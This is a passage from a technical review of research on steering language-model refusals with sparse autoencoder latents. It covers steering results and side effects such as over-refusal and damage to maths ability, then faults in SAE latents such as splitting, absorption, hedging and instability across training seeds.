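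Amplifying a latent with no obvious connection to refusal also damages the model. When the team amplified one that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, some scores fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. On a sample of 250 WildGuard prompts, fixing this latent at 12 raised refusals of safe prompts from about 6% to 30% and lowered refusals of unsafe ones from about 58% to 34%. Strongly amplifying such a latent can therefore cause over-refusal, and some of the over-refusal from latent 22373 may have the same cause.

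The team used that sample to select the refusal latents before testing them on the whole WildGuard test set. The overlap is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 30 percentage points, but the figures may be slightly too favourable.

Smaller values did much less damage. Fixing both refusal latents at 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose slightly to 84.5%. Llama 3.1 8B followed a similar pattern. The table shows how suddenly its performance broke down, using the same latent in every row.

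| Value of the latent | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Going from 2.5 to 3.0 gained two points of unsafe refusals and destroyed the model's ability to do maths. A test at a single dose could have landed on either side of that drop. (The paper's summary of the Llama results also lists 60.65% over-refusal at 2.5 on another set of prompts, XSTest. The detailed results give 8.00%, and 60.65% is the GSM8K score in the same row, so the higher figure looks like a copying error.)

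### High refusal rates in Qwen3

In June 2026, He and colleagues used a similar method to test their SAEs for Qwen3. For each model, they chose one of the latents active during an example refusal and added its decoder direction to every token except the first. They tested on WildGuard, XSTest (which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous), and a mix of the harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used. Each cell in the table gives the values before and after steering.

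| Model | Prompts | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% | 65.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mix | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% | 75.2 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% | 36.1 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% | 55.1 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mix | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% | 40.8 → 56.1 |
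| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% | 22.0 → 21.8 |

The headline refusal rates of 0.95 and 0.93 come from the 4-billion-parameter model, which also began to refuse many safe prompts. It became worse at separating safe from unsafe prompts on all three sets. The smaller model reached lower refusal rates but became better at separating the prompts on two of the three sets.

In this study's control, adding a random latent instead of the chosen one drove refusals almost to zero. Qwen3-4B refused 2.3% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 1.2% of those in the mix, although it had refused most of them without steering. He and colleagues conclude that the choice of latent is critical, and the control supports this, since one latent raised refusals and another nearly eliminated them. But if a random latent can nearly eliminate refusals, the steering was probably strong enough to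 disrupt the model. The philosophy latent in Phi-3 Mini also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, though less severely.

The dose curve supports the same conclusion. Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at a moderate dose and fell to nearly zero at higher doses, even with the chosen latent. The reported results may therefore come from doses close to those at which the model breaks down.

The study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so we can't tell how many of the steered replies made sense. This method counts gibberish as a failure to refuse and endless repetition of "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The team also did not test the model's general ability, and they chose the range of doses using the same three datasets. Repeating the experiment with several random latents, smaller doses and a judge that reads the whole reply would show whether the replies behind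 the 0.95 and 0.93 scores were coherent refusals.

### Combining suppression with refusal

The August 2026 study by Ding and colleagues comes closer to the full test. Its main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is a base model that almost never refuses. The team wrote 900 harmful requests set in plausible contexts, such as fiction or professional work, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. They revised requests that the model did not answer harmfully, which partly explains why 90.3% of its replies were harmful without steering. They chose latents and doses using two thirds of the requests and tested on the rest.

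Their method, REINS, first runs the model without steering and finds the 12 latents that most support the beginning of the harmful reply. It then runs the model again with those latents set to zero throughout, and adds fixed amounts of two refusal latents over the first eight tokens of the new reply.

Harmful replies fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and explicit refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%. Only 2.7% of replies collapsed. Two other judges put refusals at 61.0% and 62.8%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's standards. Suppression alone mostly produced safe replies that did not refuse, while adding the refusal latents alone produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. This fits the idea that harm and refusal have partly separate latents. It also means that the full effect does not measure how well a refusal direction works by itself.

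The effect was weaker on Gemma 3 1B, the only chat model in the steering experiments. Harmful replies fell from 82.0% to 51.7%, refusals reached 21.3%, and collapses rose from 0.3% to 8.0%.

The random control and the main baseline are both less informative than their names suggest. The control sets 14 random latents to zero, but each SAE has 20,480 latents, of which only about 128 are active at a time. On average, fewer than 0.1 of the 14 would be active on a given token, so the control changes almost nothing. It does not test whether adding two random latents at the same dose would have a similar effect. The main baseline, which the study attributes to O'Brien and colleagues, suppresses latents that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The original method instead amplifies a refusal latent, so the baseline's poor result (2.3% refusals and 19.0% collapsed replies) is not evidence against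 it.

REINS also had substantial side effects. On the harmless partner prompts, over-refusal rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 50.0% to 45.4%, but the score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates open-ended answers on a scale up to 10, dropped from 7.25 to 3.15. Over-refusal can explain only part of that drop, because the average would still have been about 6.1 if an extra 19% of the answers had been refusals with the lowest rating of 1. Steering can evidently damage longer replies much more than multiple-choice scores suggest.

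To limit these effects, the team added a gate that turns steering on or off based on the prompt. It compares the prompt's average latent values with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the calibration data. The gate turned steering on for 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the others. With the gate, the model still refused 62.7% of harmful requests, its over-refusal rate was 4.7%, and its MT-Bench score was 7.22.

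The gate protects harmless prompts by leaving them unsteered, so it does not make the steering more precise. Because the gate is a difference in means, it can also pick up features of the prompts that are unrelated to harm. In the study's main example, the harmful request gives several sentences of first-person background, while the harmless prompt paired with it is a single short question. Testing the gate on harmless prompts with equally long backgrounds would show whether it responds only to harm or also to the form of the request.

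## Faults in the latents and how to detect them

A refusal direction may do badly in these tests because the latents used to find it are faulty. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and an SAE can often achieve this without giving each feature its own latent. A faulty latent can still have a convincing label and clear example passages, so finding the fault takes a separate check.

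### Splitting

Splitting spreads one concept over several latents, usually because a wider dictionary has room for finer distinctions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using a task with clear right answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

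Suppose an SAE has separate latents for declining medical, legal and violent requests, and each kind makes up a third of the refused prompts. The difference between each latent's firing rates on refused and answered prompts can then be at most 0.33. A question mark latent that fires on 60% of refused prompts and 20% of answered ones has a difference of 0.40, so it would rank above all three.

To check for splitting, researchers can train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues scored these classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). They counted a feature as split if adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm once researchers have found all the latents that a feature is split into.

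### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still works on most inputs. A latent for harmful requests might fire on requests about fraud and hacking but not on requests about weapons, where a more specific latent fires instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. In an invented example, let h be the direction of harm and w the direction of weapons, at right angles and both of length 1. Every weapons request is harmful, so its activation is h + w. Other harmful requests have the activation h. The table compares two SAEs that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

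| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent: encoder row, decoder direction | h, h | h − w, h |
| Weapons latent: encoder row, decoder direction | w, w | w, h + w |
| Active latents on a weapons request | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents on any other harmful request | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 100 harmful requests, 20 about weapons | 120 | 100 |

With absorption, the general latent's value on a weapons request is (h − w) · (h + w) = 1 − 1 = 0. The weapons latent alone reconstructs the whole activation, so the SAE uses 20 fewer active latents without losing accuracy.

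Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty also rewards every small step in this direction. Let the general latent's encoder row be h − δw and the weapons latent's decoder direction be w + δh, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the average sum of the two latents' values is

(2 − δ) × share of weapons requests + share of other harmful requests

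which falls steadily as δ grows. The proof lets the weapons latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the latent needs a value of 1.41 under full absorption, still less than the total of 2 that separate latents need.

In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words starting with "s" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This second latent's cosine similarity with a raw probe for the letter was only a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Suppressing it impaired the model's spelling of the word, but not when its component along the probe direction was removed first.

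Absorption can also be partial. In one simulation, a general latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when a more specific feature was present, and to zero when the general feature was also slightly weaker than usual. In another, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still fell to 0.67. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore miss requests that activate the latent only weakly.

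Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their absorption rate is the share, among words the probe classifies correctly, on which none of the letter's own latents activate and one other latent clearly carries the information. It misses partial absorption and cases where several latents carry the information together. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cover both.

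In a refusal study, absorption would appear as misses concentrated in one topic. Researchers can collect the harmful requests that a raw probe detects and the latent does not, then sort them by subject. If most concern weapons, researchers can take each latent active on them and multiply its value by the cosine between its decoder direction and the probe's. One large product suggests absorption. Researchers should also read the missed requests, because a probe that has learned alarming vocabulary will produce false misses.

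An SAE can also lose the specific latents and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is a different fault. They consider an activation with k specific features that share a general direction, each with a distinct part of length α. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk. A single general latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

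λ > α²k / (k − 1)

This never happens when k = 1, so requests about one harmful topic at a time should not cause the loss. In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. The evidence from real SAEs is less direct because it comes from correlations in how the dictionaries of one small model are arranged.

### Hedging

An SAE that is too narrow may have only one latent for two correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the latent then mixes the two because of the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

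Suppose a single latent has to represent both harm, in the direction (1, 0), and refusal, in the direction (0, 1), and the model refuses a quarter of harmful requests. A latent that points along harm alone misses the refusal component when the model refuses, so its average squared error on harmful requests is 0.25. Tilting the latent to (0.96, 0.29) adds a small error on the requests the model answers but lowers the average to 0.17. The tilted latent has a value of 0.96 on harmful requests that the model answers, 1.25 on harmful requests that it refuses, and 0.29 on harmless requests that it refuses. It would rank well in a search for refusal latents even though it mostly tracks harm.

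A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because the tilted latent fires no more often than a pure harm latent. In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, features that tended not to occur together also mixed, so that the latent for one contained a negative component of the other. Independent features did not mix, although the feature without a latent ended up in the decoder's bias.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, their decoder directions should change along the new latents' directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, this change was much larger with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above chance with 65,536. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

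A simple check for a refusal latent is to compare its values on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. If the values are higher on the first group, the latent probably encodes harm, at least in part. A wider SAE for the same layer can show whether the narrow width caused the mixing. If the wider SAE has separate harm and refusal latents, and a weighted sum of their directions matches the narrow SAE's latent, hedging is likely. If the wider SAE has the same mixed latent, harm and refusal may occur together too often in the training text for the SAE to separate them.

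### Low sensitivity

A latent may fire on its example passages but not on close paraphrases. For instance, a refusal latent might fire on "Can you write me a prescription?" but not on "I need a prescription from you", even if the model declines both. Absorption is one possible cause.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

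Some of the 82 latents may be included by chance, since a latent that fires on 70% of similar passages would still fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Poor paraphrases are a less likely explanation. People compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, and judged 79% indistinguishable from them, versus 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

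These rates may not apply to refusal latents. The test excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens of general text or that depended on long contexts. In SAEs with a million latents, these filters removed 79% of the sample. Refusals are rare in general text, and a refusal latent may need the whole request as context, so it is better to rerun the test on refused prompts in the chat format. The model has to refuse the paraphrases too, because a refusal latent should not activate on a request that the model answers.

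### Dominant latents

Zhang and Wang argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concepts missing, no latents unused and few latents active at a time. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, sampling over 28,000 latents. Most evaluations average over latents as if they all mattered equally, but Zhang and Wang paid particular attention to dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total latent activity on an input.

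Zhang and Wang tested each latent's automated description by having a language model use it to rank three new passages on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active. Only the exact order counted as correct, so guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They interpret the lower score as hidden polysemanticity, meaning that latents which seem to represent one concept respond to several.

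The gap is small, at 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs, 5.1 for TopK and 4.0 for Matryoshka, but it remained when latents were matched by how often they fired and when the language models were changed. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, showed no significant gap, possibly because those compared here had a high L0. Dominance measures a latent's activity rather than its influence on the output, so the result does not show that the latents a model relies on most are the least interpretable. The result still matters for a search by mean difference, which favours latents with large values.

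Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some redundant latents split one direction between them, each firing in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired mostly on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either decoder direction changed the model's output in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.94 between the effects. Refusal could also be sharded, with one latent for declining questions and another for declining commands. One could detect this by finding the latents whose decoder directions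 are closest to that of a selected refusal latent and checking when they fire.

### Leftover error

Part of the refusal signal may have no latent and remain in the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. The dictionary in Kazei's study explained only half the variance, so the error could have contained much of the signal. The symptom is that the model refuses while every known refusal latent is inactive.

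The size of the missing part is easy to estimate, because every activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its error. Let v be the direction of the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and those it answered. Then

share in the error = v · (mean e on refused − mean e on answered) / v · (mean x on refused − mean x on answered)

If the two groups differ by 2.0 along v in the activations and by 1.5 in the reconstructions, a quarter of the difference is in the error. This does not prove that the SAE lost information, because an SAE that shrinks its refusal latent's values by a quarter would give the same result even if the latent tracked refusal perfectly. For the same reason, a probe that predicts refusal from the error alone is weak evidence of lost information. Comparing probes on the activation and the reconstruction, as Smith and colleagues did, is a better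 test.

*A is for Absorption* cites evidence that some of the SAE's reconstruction error is not a sum of linear features, so a larger dictionary may not recover everything. In steering experiments, researchers can add the error back after changing a latent, as Chanin and colleagues did in their spelling tests. This preserves whatever the SAE missed, so only the intended change affects the model's reply.

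### What wider and Matryoshka SAEs change

No choice of SAE reduces all these faults at once. The table combines results from the studies above with measurements by Bussmann and colleagues, who compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40.

| Fault | Wider SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More | Less: one latent per letter instead of three |
| Absorption | More | Much less |
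| Hedging | Less | More, especially in the early latents |
| Low sensitivity | More: average sensitivity falls from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million | Also gets worse with width |
| Leftover error | Less | Slightly more: 70% explained variance instead of 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs hedge more because their early latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as a very narrow SAE does. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller reconstructions less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, this weighting almost removed both faults. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each reconstruction about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark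 scores.

One of those benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, is unreliable. It tests whether removing the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on this test could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and so could scores on a related test of removing misleading correlations. Bussmann and colleagues had also used both tests as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. The most reliable benchmark was a set of classification tasks based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that distinguished similar SAEs poorly. Chanin did not evaluate the absorption rate.

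Synthetic data gives firmer support, because researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs identified the features best, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the true labels. All the features were linear directions, so nonlinear features cannot explain the gap. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer true cases but produce more false alarms, and no setting avoided both errors.

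The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use Matryoshka training, so they should show less absorption than the original Gemma Scope SAEs. However, their early, general latents may mix harm and refusal, so anyone searching for refusal should check those latents.

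## Whether the latents are the model's real units

Saying that an SAE has split or absorbed a refusal feature assumes that the model has such a feature. This is a safe assumption with synthetic data, because researchers choose the true features themselves. But nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, and there may not be one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe what such a list would have to be like. It would be complete, unique (no other list is equally good) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

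A list with all three properties could still be only a neat description of the activations, so it also matters whether the model uses these units in its computation. For example, a latent that fires on the word "bomb" may reappear every time researchers train an SAE but have no effect on refusal. It is also possible for a latent to influence refusal reliably in one SAE and have no counterpart in the next.

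### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the activations had only one good decomposition and training always found it, two SAEs trained with different seeds would contain the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the outputs of MLPs, the operations that follow attention in each transformer layer and process each token separately.

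Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents, and ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

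Latents without a counterpart often had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the alignment between the two was 0.10. A convincing description of a refusal latent is therefore not evidence that another training run would produce the same latent. A similar latent in a neighbouring layer is also weak evidence if the SAEs come from Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in that suite.

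These percentages count all latents equally, although some matter much more than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions, and the SAEs were trained on activations from a different part of a different model. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

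The team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared the effects of removing each kind. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair. Removing stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. These results are encouraging for anyone whose refusal latent turns out to be stable, but refusal is rare in ordinary text, and latents that seldom fire are more often unstable.

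The unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same part of activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. For example, two SAEs could describe the same three dimensions using different sets of directions.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) |
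| Weights that rebuild (1, 2, 0) | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Direction with the largest weight | (0, 1, 0) | (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) |

No direction in A has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in B, so by the usual threshold the two SAEs have no latents in common. But both reconstruct (1, 2, 0) exactly. If that vector is the difference between refused and answered prompts, steering with the most heavily weighted latent gives a different direction for each SAE, while the weighted sum of the latents' directions is the same for both.

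The sum is stable because it does not separate the features. It is the original difference-in-means vector, including any harm or topic features that vector contained. If SAEs trained with different seeds divide the region containing harm and refusal differently, the supposed refusal latent depends on the seed, and only the mixed vector is reproducible.

One can check for this by building the refusal direction in two SAEs with different seeds and comparing the final vectors. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is too generous here, because at that value only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other. Showing that both vectors lie in the region spanned by unstable latents is also not enough. In GPT-2 that region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so much of almost any vector would lie inside it.

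Researchers who can train several SAEs can also favour stable latents from the start. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and initialised new SAEs with the latents that had recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

Training on more data also makes latents more reproducible, even when it barely improves reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents that were reproducible by Paulo and Belrose's definition.

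| Training activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 25 million activations, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the large SAEs. The two latents in a pair that fell below the threshold could have quite different meanings. In one such pair, a latent for medical topics was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

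The shares may even be too high, because the small and large SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which is unlikely to be chance among thousands of latents. Comparing two SAEs trained on 500 million activations each, with different seeds, would show how much of the remaining gap more data can close.

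A small SAE trained specially for refusal, for example on 50 million activations from conversations, may reconstruct those activations well and still contain refusal latents that a longer training run would not reproduce. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study draws conclusions about individual latents.

### Missing features and composite ones

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Suppose an activation is r + m, where r represents refusal, m represents medicine, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A small SAE has a latent for refusal but none for medicine. The table shows the effect of adding latents from a larger SAE.

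| Change to the small SAE | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | 1 |
| Add a latent for medicine | r + m | 0 |
| Add another latent for refusal | 2r | 2 |
| Add a latent for declining medical requests | 2r + m | 1 |
| Replace the refusal latent with that one | r + m | 0 |

Leask and colleagues would call the medicine latent "novel", because it adds information that the small SAE lacked. The extra refusal latent is a "reconstruction" latent, because adding it makes the error worse unless it replaces the existing refusal latent.

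Trying every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2 Small, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Across five SAEs, ranging from 768 to 12,288 latents, each larger SAE contained novel latents that the previous one had missed. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and the team found no size at which novel latents stopped appearing.

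A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain simpler parts, either. The latent for declining medical requests may be a combination, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which take the decoder directions of another SAE as input and represent each one as a sum of a few parts. A meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into scientist, Germany and famous person, among other parts. The parts were similar to latents in smaller SAEs.

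A meta-SAE might help recover a general refusal direction from a wide SAE that has only topic-specific latents. If the directions for declining medical, legal and violent requests all contain the same part, that part is a good candidate for the general direction. But a meta-SAE is still an SAE, trained to find sparse descriptions, and decomposing a direction into a sum of parts does not show that the model builds it that way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

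With synthetic data, researchers can count the features an SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. The recovery rates of 7% to 9% mentioned earlier come from a more realistic version, in which some features were thousands of times as common as others. In that version, TopK, the fourth design, recovered 43% of the features, although it explained about 71% of the variance, the same as the other three designs.

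Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. If each SAE had found exactly the most common features, the cut-off would have been about 1 in 1,100 for TopK and 1 in 35 for the others. A refusal feature that appears once in 5,000 tokens of chat would be too rare to meet either cut-off.

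These cut-offs do not carry over directly to language models, because the synthetic task was harder in at least one respect. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one of them is typically about 0.44, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example with 50 active features in 2,048 dimensions. Researchers have also found refusal latents in real SAEs. Still, the test shows that the lack of a refusal latent in an SAE is poor evidence that the model has no refusal feature, even when the SAE explains most of the variance.

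### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Latents could also reflect patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the latents and score the labels. For the larger models, the scores with random weights were close to those with trained weights.

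A transformer with random weights can't predict text, but its activations still reflect the current token, since every token has its own starting vector. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular word, and a language model can label it accurately. As a control, the study gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

In trained models, latents responded to an increasingly wide range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a label such as "the word bomb" is easy to write and verify.

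The same control would be useful in a search for refusal latents. Researchers could run the search on a randomised copy of the chat model, labelling each prompt by whether the original model refused it. The copy cannot refuse, so any latent in it that separates refused from accepted prompts must be responding to the words in the prompts. If the best latents in the original model separate the prompts no better, they may also be responding to the words.

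Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability and on classification tasks using a few latents, where they scored 0.69 compared with 0.72. On a causal test of whether changing latents can alter one attribute without affecting others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

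Soft-frozen SAEs start from random directions but can still learn quite a lot about individual features, which may explain part of their success. In Gemma 2 2B, they had 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 entries. Among that many random directions, the closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with it. Rotating that direction toward the feature as far as the rule permits, about 37°, would raise the cosine to roughly two thirds.

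The two studies show that good scores on these metrics don't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. A trained SAE may still contain a very good refusal latent alongside thousands of arbitrary ones, but each latent needs its own evidence, which a good average score for the dictionary doesn't provide. A demanding control for refusal would be to use the same rules to choose the best refusal latent from a trained SAE and from a soft-frozen one, then steer with each. If they worked equally well, the selection rules and the labelled prompts would explain the result, and full training of the dictionary would have contributed little.

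### Neurons and directions are different objects

In the most direct sense, a "real unit" is one that the model uses in its computation. Neurons are an obvious candidate. An MLP expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. Because the function acts on each number separately, rotating the list would change what the model computes. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual entries need not mean anything.

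When neuron i has the activation hᵢ, it adds hᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, where wᵢ is a fixed vector. The component of the stream along a refusal direction v is therefore a sum of contributions:

v · x = v · (starting vector) + v · (attention outputs) + Σ hᵢ (wᵢ · v)

Some models rescale an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and each neuron's term hᵢ(wᵢ · v) must then include that rescaling. One neuron with hᵢ = 5 and wᵢ · v = 0.4 adds 2 to the refusal component, as do 200 neurons that add 0.01 each. The refusal component can therefore be large even if no neuron is specific to refusal, and evidence that neurons are meaningful is not by itself evidence against a refusal direction in the residual stream.

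In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write into a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than among neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be easy to interpret while the residual stream still needs a tool such as an SAE.

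In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons are a poor basis for tracing a model's computations, as most researchers thought until recently. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that produces this preference. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained. They also did the reverse, setting the units inside the circuit to their averages.

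Circuits of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated it. Circuits of neurons could therefore be about as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. The output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its entries had to be about 100 times as large.

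Neurons have no reconstruction error, and they don't change with the seed of a separate training run. But the test used short, templated sentences. Choosing a verb form is also much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request, so a small circuit for verb forms doesn't guarantee a small one for refusal.

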